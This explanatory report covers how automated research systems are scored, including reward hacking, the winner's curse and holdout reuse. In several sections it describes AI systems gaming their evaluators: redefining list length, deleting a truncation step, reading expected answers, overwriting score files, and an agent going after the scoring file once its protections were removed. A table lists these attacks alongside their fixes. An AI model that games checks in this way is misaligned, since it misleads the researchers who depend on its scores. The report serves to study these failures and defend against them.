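# Evaluating automated research outputs for quality, diversity and originality: metrics and their pitfalls

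## How automated research systems produce and score their outputs

An automated research system is software that does part or all of a research project with little human supervision. Its output may be a hypothesis, a computer program, a mathematical object, a proof or a complete paper. Most current systems rely on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text that returns text or code in response to a written prompt. In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) report one system that wrote papers for about $15 each and another that finished 100 papers in 228 hours. Nobody can read everything at that rate, so these systems also need an evaluator to score the outputs. The evaluator can be a test program, a proof checker, a language model or a person, and how far a score can be trusted depends mostly on which of these assigned it.

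### One search loop, step by step

In a search loop, a system generates candidates, scores them and builds new candidates from the best. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, is a clear example because its evaluator is usually ordinary code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) first described the system in *AlphaEvolve*, and Google made it generally available on its cloud service in July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026).

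The user supplies a statement of the problem, a starting program, which can be crude, and a function that takes a candidate and returns one or more numbers, with higher numbers for better candidates. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, give a simple case. The aim is to draw a network of 50 points with as many connecting lines as possible, without ever creating a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. The scoring function runs the program, counts the lines in the network that comes out, and subtracts a penalty for every triangle and four-line loop. From there the cycle runs by itself:

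1. The system draws a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt containing these programs, their scores and any background that the user has provided.
3. The language model replies with an edit: a block of code to find and a block to put in its place.
4. The system applies the edit to the parent, which yields a child program.
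5. The evaluator runs the child and scores it, and the child goes into the database, where it may become a parent in turn.

The database chooses parents using ideas from two older methods of evolutionary computing. MAP-Elites keeps the best program in each of many categories, and island models let several populations develop separately. Both keep a variety of programs available, because a search that builds only on its current best programs tends to end up refining a single design. Scoring one candidate can take up to around 100 hours of computing, so users can arrange the tests in stages. A candidate then reaches the harder tests only after doing well on the easier ones.

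AlphaEvolve rewrites programs even when the goal is a mathematical object such as a network. Georgiev and colleagues point out that the best objects often have short descriptions in code, while the many mediocre ones that trap an ordinary search may not. When they wanted only the object, and not a readable method for constructing it, they had AlphaEvolve write programs that searched for the object within a fixed time. Each program received the score of the best object it found.

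Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) that takes 48 multiplications of single numbers and works for complex numbers. Applying the method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. The scoring code rounded the entries of each candidate procedure to whole or half numbers, so that an approximately correct procedure could not pass for an exact one. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. The scoring functions measured how good these constructions were, but distinguishing new ones from rediscoveries (outputs that reproduce a known result) required comparing them with the published record.

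The loop has uses outside mathematics. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports improving a model for planning power flows in electricity grids, which then found workable solutions over 88% of the time, up from 14%. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same design developed outside Google DeepMind, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 test problems.

Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* lists the language models, the program database and the prompt builder as parts of the service, but leaves the evaluator to the customer. Accounts differ on how hard that work is. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem, whereas the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding the constraints that steered AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Both accounts are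 plausible, because a first scoring function is quick to write but its gaps may show only after a search has run into them.

### Agents that write whole papers

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system built to take a machine-learning topic from first idea to finished manuscript. It collects research ideas and discards those that a literature search shows are too similar to published work. It then writes and runs experiments, trying many versions of the code and carrying the best into the next stage, before drafting the paper. An Automated Reviewer, also a language model, produces five separate reviews, then weighs them in a further pass to reach an accept or reject decision.

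A few lines of code can check whether a network contains a triangle, but no such test exists for the quality of a paper. The Automated Reviewer scores papers for soundness, presentation and contribution, and its builders could check those scores only against the decisions of human reviewers, who often disagree. The builders also submitted three papers, selected from a larger batch, to a conference workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. One scored above the acceptance threshold, but the builders judged that none would have met the standard of the main conference.

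### Which evaluator for which output

| Output | Evaluators available | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Idea (a hypothesis or research proposal) | Experts or a language model; an experiment, once somebody runs it | Before the experiment, whether the idea works |
| Program | Automatic tests of correctness, speed or accuracy | Behaviour on inputs outside the tests |
| Construction (an object with stated properties, such as the network above) | A program that checks the properties | Whether a better one exists |
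| Proof | A proof checker if the proof is formal; otherwise expert readers or a language model | For a formal proof, whether the formal statement matches the intended one |
| Paper | Human reviewers or a language model; a rerun of any code | Whether the claims are true and matter |

A formal proof is written in a computer language such as Lean, which lets a small program check every step. Even this strong check supports only a limited claim. For each kind of output, Li's *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a claim that the evidence supports and a stronger one that it does not. For example, passing its tests shows that a program meets the stated constraints, but not why it works. A computed score can also stand in for a physical measurement. When AlphaEvolve searches for new materials, its top-scoring candidates are only leads, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture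 Machines* (2026), because somebody still has to make a promising catalyst and measure it.

For ideas and papers, the cheapest evaluator is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or rank outputs. The model either scores one output alone (pointwise judging), as the Automated Reviewer does, or chooses between two (pairwise judging). AlphaEvolve offers an optional judge for properties that are hard to capture in code, such as simplicity. A judge works quickly and needs no formal definition of quality. However, models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more judges. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a panel of nine model judges whose votes were equivalent to about two independent votes.

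### Good, new and different

Quality is how well an output does what the system's designers want, such as proving a theorem, saving computing time or establishing a true and useful fact. An output is novel if its content does not appear in a stated reference set, the body of earlier work used for comparison, at a stated date. It is original if it is also neither an obvious step from earlier work nor an unacknowledged copy of it. Diversity is how much the outputs in a set differ from one another.

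In a hypothetical example, a search loop writes programs that load parcels into vans. Each program's score is the average share of van space it fills on a fixed set of test orders.

| Program | Method | Space filled | Already published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The best published method, reproduced | 90% | Yes |
| B | Loads parcels in alphabetical order of surname | 55% | No |
| C | Reserves a corner of each van for awkward shapes | 94% | No |
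| D | The same as C, with one constant changed from 0.30 to 0.31 | 94% | No |
| E | Plans each van backwards from the last delivery | 93% | No |

Program A is good but already known, and B is new but worthless. C and D are both good and both absent from the literature, but anyone who has C gains almost nothing from D. A system that keeps the two highest scorers would keep C and D. Keeping C and E instead would yield two separate ideas, although E scores one percentage point lower than D. The table does not show whether C is original. If any specialist would have tried a reserved corner next, C is novel but not original.

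Software can flag D as a near-copy with a similarity function, a rule that gives a number for how alike two outputs are. Many such rules compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text or program, arranged so that similar items lie close together; a neural network usually computes it. A common measure for two lists u and v is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

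The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles. Real embeddings often have hundreds of entries or more, but as a small example, if the embeddings of C, D and E are (4, 3), (3, 4) and (−3, 4), each has length 5. The similarity of C and D is 24/25, or 0.96, and that of C and E is 0. Comparing C with every published method this way gives a rough measure of its novelty. But similar code can behave differently. For example, reversing one inequality sign could ruin C while barely changing its embedding.

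### Proxy scores and Goodhart's law

A delivery firm wants cheap, reliable deliveries every day of the year. The share of space filled on some test orders is only a proxy score for that, meaning the number the search maximises in place of the quality its designers want.

Small choices in a proxy can matter a great deal, as the 50-point network shows. One way to write its score is

score = L − p(T + F)

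where L is the number of lines, T the number of triangles, F the number of four-line loops, and p the penalty for each. The best network that obeys the rules has 175 lines, so it scores 175. A network that joins every point to every other has 1,225 lines, 19,600 triangles and 690,900 four-line loops. If the user sets p at 0.001, this network scores 1,225 − 710.5 = 514.5 and wins easily, although no network breaks the rules more often. With p at 1 or above the problem disappears. Deleting a line from a forbidden loop then costs one point and wins back at least one, so no rule-breaking network can outscore the best legal one.

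Sometimes a search works better when its score differs from the stated goal. For a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between cylinders rather than the number of cylinders touching. This made the search faster and more successful, presumably because near misses then scored better than wide ones.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. This can happen in a search loop because the loop selects whatever raises the score, whether or not it is related to quality, and generates the next candidates from it. The extreme case is reward hacking, in which a system raises the proxy score by exploiting a fault in the evaluator without doing the intended task. Novelty and diversity scores can fail in the same way. For example, a system that maximises the distance between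 embeddings might increase that distance through odd wording alone.

### The position in late 2026

AI has produced machine-checked proofs on famous open problems where a reliable checker exists. In September 2026, about ten thousand agents (language models that use tools and work in a loop) running an OpenAI model took 88 hours to produce a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Later that month, independent mathematicians were still reviewing the result, including whether the Lean statement matches the mathematical claim, which Lean cannot check. In November, *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) described how teams of agents and formal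 checking can improve quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes.

Open-ended work is much harder to assess. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a research field or topic and access to literature and software, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced material for 45 papers and 8 programmes of laboratory experiments. Reviewing all of it would take one person about 160 working days at three days per item, which Gusev and Bernal Neira consider a low estimate. They had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but that does not show how much of the rest is sound.

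Google DeepMind describes validation as the new bottleneck in science because agents can now produce many ideas easily, while testing them remains slow and expensive outside mathematics and computer science. The company has an interest in promoting its agents, but Gusev and Bernal Neira reached a similar view from their own backlog. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

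One of Google DeepMind's success stories shows why it is hard to check how a system ranks new hypotheses. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. Before they had published the answer, Penadés put the question to Co-Scientist, an agent that generates and ranks hypotheses. Within two days it returned five explanations, with the team's own at the top. Penadés could tell the ranking was right because his laboratory had already done the work.

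## What an automatic score certifies, and how search exploits its faults

An automatic evaluator tests one precisely stated condition. When the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is a theorem, and reviewers don't have to reread the proof, which may run to thousands of lines. They still have to read the statement and the definitions it relies on.

### What a pass means

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose somebody translates it into Lean and forgets the words "above 2". The smallest sum of two primes is 4, so the number 2 refutes the translated statement, and Lean will accept a disproof of a few lines. The disproof is valid but has no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture. Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem, because any conclusion follows from them. A search loop that earns credit for every accepted proof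 is likely to find such errors, since they make the task far easier than proving the intended theorem.

Lean does not compare a proof with the published record either, so a checked proof may be a rediscovery. It may also settle a question of no interest. In September 2026 Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, raised a broader objection in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that AI companies use famous problems as a benchmark when solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. On that view, a company could produce correct proofs of famous theorems and leave mathematicians knowing little more about why the theorems hold. This would be an example of Goodhart's law without reward hacking, because the proofs are genuine and the checker has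 no fault.

A scoring program usually certifies less than a proof checker, because it tests only some of the cases that matter. For example, Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The sets lay in a finite space whose coordinates are whole numbers that wrap round at a prime, as hours wrap round at 12. They wanted a construction that works for infinitely many primes, but the scoring program could only build the set for many specific primes and average the sizes.

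Getting from those scores to a theorem took several more steps. Georgiev and colleagues asked Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, for a formula for the exact size and a proof of it, and compared the formula with computed sizes for several primes. AlphaProof, another Google system, translated the three-dimensional proof into Lean. The four-dimensional proof was too hard for AlphaProof as it stood in 2025, and there was no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, so the mathematicians checked the argument by hand. They also noticed that the four-dimensional construction essentially matched a published one outside a three-dimensional part of the space, which neither the score nor a Lean proof would have revealed.

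Evaluators can also reject good work. In the SWE-bench benchmark, models fix reported problems in real software and are graded by tests. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) reports that when OpenAI had annotators examine a sample of these tasks in 2024, they flagged 38.3% for underspecified problem statements and 61.1% for tests that may reject valid solutions. For its own programming benchmark, *Multi-step SWE* takes the instructions and the tests from the same existing source wherever possible, such as a language specification and its official test suite. In a search loop, wrongly accepting a program is usually worse than wrongly rejecting one, because the accepted program may become the top scorer and the parent of many later candidates, while a rejection loses only one candidate among thousands.

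### Reward hacking, formally

Joar Skalse and colleagues gave a formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022). It compares policies, where a policy is a rule for producing outputs, such as a language model at one point in its training. Write R(π) for the average proxy score of a policy π, and C(π) for its average true value. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

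R(π′) > R(π) and C(π′) < C(π)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the score and lowers the quality.

The 50-point network shows how demanding this definition is. Suppose that a network that obeys the rules is worth its number of lines and one that breaks them is worth nothing. With a penalty of 1 for each forbidden loop, no rule-breaking network can outscore the best legal one. The proxy is still hackable, because a network with 101 lines and one triangle scores 100 and is worth nothing, while a legal network with 90 lines scores 90 and is worth 90. A search that reaches the best network avoids this problem, but one that stops early could end on a worthless network. The definition covers only whether such a pair exists, not how likely a search is to find it.

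### How acceptance and error can rise together

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when this happens during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a model produces answers, an automatic verifier accepts or rejects each one, and training makes answers like the accepted ones more likely. The paper assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, called hacks.

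Let a be the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, and h the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The share of all answers that are correct is then

c = a(1 − h)

Training pushes up a and is indifferent to h. If a rises from 50% to 80% while h rises from 30% to 60%, the correct share falls from 35% to 32%, although the training curve shows a large improvement. In general, with a dot for the rate of change, correctness falls whenever

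a·ḣ > (1 − h)·ȧ

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance.

Moya and colleagues also derive what makes h grow. For each group of answers, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which gives the change in the model's parameters that makes the group more likely fastest. With G for correct answers, H for hacks and N for rejected answers, the hacked share grows exactly when

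(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + h |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The squared term, which they call hack bias, is never negative. It grows with h because more of the training signal comes from hacks when more of the accepted answers are hacks. The product before it, which they call leakage, can have either sign. It is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct ones. If leakage is negative enough to outweigh hack bias, the hacked share shrinks.

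In a simple simulation, the outcome depended on what share of the accepted answers were hacks at the start. When half were hacks, correctness fell throughout. When 10% were, acceptance and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness first rose and then fell, so anyone who checked only early on would have seen the improvement and missed the decline.

Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct. The researchers had chosen the weak verifier and misleading hints deliberately, and had included hacks in the model's earlier training. The result therefore shows how large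 the gap between acceptance and correctness can be, but gives little evidence of how often such gaps occur.

The training record, which contains prompts, answers and verdicts, would look the same whether every accepted answer was correct or half of them were wrong, because true correctness plays no part in the training. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor restricted to this record can distinguish the two cases, and that no correction based on it can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. A person who reads the answers and knows the subject may well spot the hacks, but does so using information from outside the record.

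The growth formula applies to training, where the model itself changes. It does not carry over directly to the many search loops in which the model stays fixed and only the pool of programs changes. The limit on detection still applies to these loops, since it requires only that the evaluator be the sole source of information about correctness.

### Exploited evaluators in program search

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in their study of 67 mathematical problems, in which AlphaEvolve raised the score through a loophole in the setup. Some loopholes arose because a condition that had to hold everywhere was tested only at sample points. Suppose a problem requires a function never to drop below zero, but the scoring program checks only whole numbers. The function −sin²(πx) passes because it is zero at every whole number, although it is negative everywhere in between.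 With a finer grid, a function can still be negative between the test points. If the slope is known never to exceed K in size and the test points are a distance d apart, requiring a value of at least Kd/2 at every test point rules this out, because any point between them is within d/2 of a test point and the function can fall by at most Kd/2 over that distance.

Other loopholes came from relying on answers from cheap, unreliable language models. Some searches also drifted towards trivial solutions. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that designing a scoring function to exclude these was often the key to a new result.

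*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that reward hacks were a frequent cause of failure across more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments run by 11 mathematicians. One participant found that a program had defined its own kind of list and "updated the meaning of length". In Python, code that defines a new type can also define how the length of its objects is calculated, so a scoring program that measures such an object receives whatever number the candidate program supplies. The exploit worked even though AlphaEvolve could not edit the scoring program. One fix is to accept only plain built-in types as output.

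An exploit can also start with an error close to a typo. When a language model reads a long text, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in a KV cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) evolved programs that choose which entries to discard. Two of four runs produced programs that scored 95.6 on a long-text test while supposedly discarding 88% of the cache, compared with 95.7 when the model discarded nothing.

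The scores were suspiciously close, so Poudel and colleagues checked which tokens the programs had kept. The programs had kept all of them, because an edit had deleted a few characters from the line that cuts the ranked list to the permitted length. The evaluator measured accuracy but did not check the compression. After Poudel and colleagues restored the missing step and enforced the length, the same two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. Neither improved on ChunkKV, an existing method that scored 69.2 on the same test.

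*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) evolved the harness of a coding agent, meaning the prompts, tools and control program around its language model. The agent had to fill in missing code in real software projects so that the result worked and resisted a known attack. With the original harness, it did both on 46.7% of 30 tasks. In one variant of the search, the model that proposed changes could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any new harness that did not lower the share of working solutions. This variant scored 100% on both function and security.

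Yu and colleagues then examined the winning agent's work and found that its code was not secure. They give no corrected score for it. They blame the acceptance rule, which relied on scores from the same 30 tasks the search was optimising, and argue for judging security on tasks kept out of the search.

That diagnosis makes the case close to overfitting to the metric. They found a clearer example of overfitting in another system, the Darwin Gödel Machine. Several of its harnesses treated every bug as a kind common in the search tasks. Its security score rose by 20 points on those tasks but did not rise on tasks with unfamiliar kinds of crash. An agent built this way does repair the bugs it was designed for, whereas the cache programs did no part of their task.

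### Why one exploit spreads

A long search is likely to produce even rare exploits. If each candidate has a one in a thousand chance of containing one, independently of the others, the chance of at least one among 5,000 candidates is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Because an exploit raises the score, selection then favors candidates that contain it, and it becomes more common.

In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) ran a search for ways to place 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best valid sums are close to 2.636. In runs with their stronger model and no filter against hacks, the top recorded score exceeded ten billion.

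The search kept five populations, or islands, of at most five programs each. It drew 70% of parents from the top fifth of an island by score, which on a full island is a single program. Once a hack is the top program, about 70% of new candidates on the island start from it. They inherit the fault unless an edit removes it, and removing it lowers the score to that of a genuine packing, which makes the candidate much less likely to become a parent. At regular intervals the search also copied the best programs to neighbouring islands, so a hack could reach all five. A genuine packing can't displace the hack, because no genuine packing can score above 3.

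A hack can displace a legitimate program during the search. In a later run by Poudel and colleagues, the leading program at step 1,073 scored 90.7 and actually discarded 83% of the cache. By step 1,264, a program that discarded nothing had taken the lead with 95.6, and the search had dropped the earlier program. Poudel and colleagues reported the earlier program as the result of the run.

Ishibashi and colleagues warn that a single hack can make the rest of a search meaningless, but in their own experiments the better of two unfiltered runs with the stronger model still contained a valid packing scoring 2.63599, the same as the best filtered run. The islands may have kept some programs free of hacks, or the best packing may have appeared before the hacks spread. Two runs are too few to tell.

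### Defences and what they miss

The easiest defence is to check the output against rules before scoring it. Poudel and colleagues now check that a cache program returns the required number of entries, all different and all in range. A program that breaks a rule is invalid and left out of the ranking, however accurate the model remains. Some rules can be derived mathematically. Circles that fit in the unit square without overlapping have a total area of at most 1, so the squares of their radii add up to at most 1/π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of 26 radii is then at most √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues discarded scores above 3 when reporting the unfiltered runs, which could not have removed a valid result. But a faulty program that reported 2.7 would have passed this filter and been taken for a new record.

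Output rules catch only violations of requirements that somebody thought to set, and only if the software enforces them. Poudel and colleagues had marked the part of the program that selects entries as off limits. But the instructions to the language model did not mention the marks, and the search software accepted edits both inside and outside the marked section. The hack at step 1,264 came from an edit to the marked code.

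Separating the grader from the candidate prevents tampering, but it doesn't correct mistakes the designers made about what to measure. Yu and colleagues ran each evaluation in an isolated container with no network access, and restored the scoring files after every round of edits. When they removed these protections as a test, the agent immediately targeted the scoring file and the run reported 100% on every measure. But the other perfect score, for insecure code, came from a run with all the protections in place. The redefined length also got past a scoring program that AlphaEvolve could not edit.

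Designers can look for those mistakes by attacking the grader before anyone relies on it. Zeng and colleagues did this for their benchmark and list attacks that succeeded against early versions.

| Attack | False result | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Store earlier outputs and return them when an input repeats | 194-fold speed-up, against 38-fold for the reference solution | Change the inputs on every timed call |
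| Read the expected answers from the disk | 62 of 133 cases passed | Run the program without permission to read them |
| Wrap the official software instead of writing a new version | Step passed | Scan every file that the agent can write for official code |
| Switch off the warnings that the grader counts | Warning check passed | Capture warnings inside the running program |
| Overwrite the file that holds the score | Step passed | Send the score by a route that the agent cannot write to |

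This kind of testing finds only the attacks that the testers can think of. The AlphaEvolve interface in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* included a critique agent that compared each new setup with a list of known reward hacks. It caught common hacks before the search began, but new ones still appeared often during the runs. A grader that works with one model may also fail with a stronger one. In the circle-packing runs with a filter, Ishibashi and colleagues recorded hacks in 7.8% to 16.6% of programs from the stronger model and in none from the weaker one. This is thin evidence for a trend, since it comes from one task and two models with two runs per setting, but it is a reason to repeat the attacks whenever a more capable model is used for the search.

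The filter in those runs was a second agent that read each candidate's code after scoring and removed any candidate it judged to be exploiting the evaluator. Such an agent can catch hacks that no written rule covers, but it can also be wrong. Ishibashi and colleagues did not measure how often it was, so the hack rates above reflect its unverified judgments. It ran on the cheaper of their two models, which may have missed exploits written by the stronger one. The inspections also used part of a fixed budget. With the stronger model and otherwise equal settings, the filtered runs produced 338 programs on average and the unfiltered runs 452, with the same best valid score.

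Yu and colleagues similarly use a language model to estimate the risk that each edit fits only the search tasks. They withhold the records of failed tasks from this judge, because almost any edit looks justified next to a failure that it fixes. To test the judge, they designed 11 kinds of deliberate fault, from a task's name written into the code to a rule of thumb that holds only for the search tasks, and four harmless edits that look suspicious. The paper describes this test but does not give detection rates. They acknowledge that a test with planted faults cannot measure how well the judge would detect kinds of fault that nobody has thought of, so they use the judge only as a quick screen before testing on held-out tasks.

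Held-out tasks expose harnesses like those of the Darwin Gödel Machine. They also correct for the luck that inflates the best of many scores, even when the evaluator has no fault. But they do not expose a fault that the held-out test shares with the search evaluator. For the cache programs, for example, the search evaluator used a small part of the long-text test and the score of 95.6 came from the full test, but neither checked how much the programs had kept.

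Catching a shared fault takes information from outside the evaluator, such as an audit that establishes whether an accepted output is correct. In the digit experiment, Moya and colleagues used audits to steer training away from hacks. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. Those audits were free of error because digit sequences have a definite right answer, which research proposals lack.

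## Why the best score found overstates quality

A top score can mislead even when the evaluator has no flaw to exploit. A candidate overfits to the metric when it scores higher on the data or checks used during a search than on new ones of the same kind. Part of this gap comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores, and part can come from reusing the same test data repeatedly.

The best score found overstates quality when the score is an average over a sample, such as a set of test orders, exam questions or random starting points. Exact scores don't have this problem. If a legal 50-point network has 175 lines, that count is correct however many networks the search tried.

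### The winner's curse

The delivery firm from the parcel example cares how much van space a program fills over a whole year, but the evaluator measures this on a sample of orders. So

measured score = true quality + noise

The noise comes from which test orders are sampled, since some orders happen to suit some programs. Rerunning a program on the same orders doesn't remove this noise, because it gives the same score. The noise averages zero over all possible samples, so the score of a program picked in advance is right on average. But the top scorer comes first partly because of quality and partly because of luck, so its score is too high on average, an effect called the winner's curse.

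Suppose that every program truly fills 70% of the space, and that the noise is independent between programs and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The search then has nothing to find. The best of K scores still averages

70 + 2κ

where κ is the average value of the largest of K draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates, κ is about 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24, which gives best scores of 73.1, 75.0 and 76.5. The log of this search would show an improvement of several points, all of it luck.

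Now let true quality vary between programs with a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the scores is 1 from quality plus 4 from noise. The best straight-line prediction of quality from score has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the scores. The covariance is just the variance of quality, because the noise is unrelated to it. For a program that scores x points above the average of 70,

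expected true quality = 70 + x · 1/(1 + 4) = 70 + 0.2x

The 0.2 is called the shrinkage factor. It is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences.

| Candidates | Average best score, all truly worth 70 | Average best score, quality varies | True quality of that winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 70.7 |
| 100 | 75.0 | 75.6 | 71.1 |
| 1,000 | 76.5 | 77.2 | 71.4 |

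The best of 1,000 candidates should therefore score about 5.8 points lower on fresh orders, give or take the noise in the new measurement. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds about 1.6 points to the winning score but only 0.3 to the winner's quality.

Published figures for the winner's curse aren't always comparable, because the term has several definitions. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes two gaps. The first, between the winner's score and the winner's true value, is 5.8 points here. The second is between the winner's score and the true value of the best option available. That true value averages about 73.2 for these 1,000 programs, so the second gap is 4.0 points.

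Measuring each candidate several times can be a better use of a budget than generating more candidates. With 250 candidates and four independent measurements of each, averaging reduces the noise variance from 4 to 1 and raises the shrinkage factor to 0.5. The winner's true quality is then about 72.0 on average, compared with 71.4 for 1,000 candidates measured once.

### The size of the gap in real loops

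In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured how much the score overstated accuracy in loops where language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions of the current instruction. The loop scored them on a selection set, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 items that the loop never used. With 16 selection items, the final score exceeded that accuracy by 13 to 20 points, depending on the model and task. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

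After the first rewrite, most of the proposed changes made the instructions worse, so an apparent improvement was more likely to be due to luck. Suppose a rewrite lowers true accuracy by 2 points and the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 2 points. The rewrite still scores higher than the current instruction about 16% of the time, and in those cases the gain recorded in the log averages about 1 point.

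A larger selection set made the reported scores more accurate but did not always produce better instructions. It increased the real gains on question classification but not on school mathematics. In GEPA, a published prompt optimiser that Hu and Tang also tested, it brought no detectable benefit, perhaps because the smaller set allowed about ten times as many candidates. GEPA's reported gains still depended heavily on the size of the set. When it started from an already good program and used a selection set of 16 items, it reported gains of 25 points on each of two tasks, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

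Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for accepting a change, including choosing a change on one half of the selection set and confirming it on the other, but none reliably improved whole runs. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as a typical gain, so confirming an improvement of a few points would take a few hundred items.

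### How a reused test set leaks

The arithmetic above assumes the candidates were written before anyone saw a score. But a search loop writes new candidates in response to earlier scores, and every score carries some information about the test items.

In an extreme case, an evaluator reports the exact percentage correct on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A program can submit arbitrary answers, then change one and resubmit. If the score rises by 0.1 points, the new answer is right; if it falls, the old one was. Repeating this for each question gives the program a perfect score after about 1,000 submissions, but no ability to answer any other question. An ordinary search does something similar, though it isn't designed to. It keeps edits that raise the score, including some that help only on these particular questions, and later candidates inherit them.

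If all k candidates are fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the damage. On n test items, the chance that any of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n)

With 10,000 items and a 5% chance of failure, ε is about 2.3 points for 1,000 candidates and 3.0 points for a million. The inequality does not apply in this form when candidates depend on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder* that the error of an ordinary competition leaderboard can then grow with the square root of k. In that worst case, a thousand times as many submissions would multiply the error by about 32.

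### The reusable holdout

One remedy is to let the search consult the protected data only through a program that reveals very little. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give such a program, called Thresholdout. It works with a training set, which the search may use freely, and a holdout set, which only Thresholdout can read. The operator sets a tolerance T, for example 1 point, and a budget B for the number of times the search may overfit. For each candidate:

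1. Thresholdout computes the candidate's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It compares the difference between the two with T, after adding random noise to T.
3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training score, so the search learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout score plus some random noise, and takes 1 off the budget.
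5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

A candidate that scores 82.0 on the training set and 81.6 on the holdout set would normally get the answer 82.0. One that scores 90 and 80 would get an answer close to 80 and use up part of the budget. The noise keeps any single holdout item from having much influence on any answer, a property known as differential privacy. This defeats the trick of changing one answer at a time.

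Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions Thresholdout can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that few of the candidates overfit. The guarantee assumes the score is an average over items drawn independently from one source. To keep 1,000 answers within 5 points of the truth with 95% probability and a budget of 10, the theorem requires about 69 million holdout items. Smaller sets may work well in practice, but the theorem does not cover them.

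### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit predictions repeatedly and a public leaderboard shows their best results. It requires no training set and adds no noise. The operator picks a step size η. In terms of scores where higher is better, the rules are:

1. Start with a posted best below any possible score.
2. Score each new submission on the hidden data.
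3. If it beats the posted best by more than η, post the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise, post the old best again.

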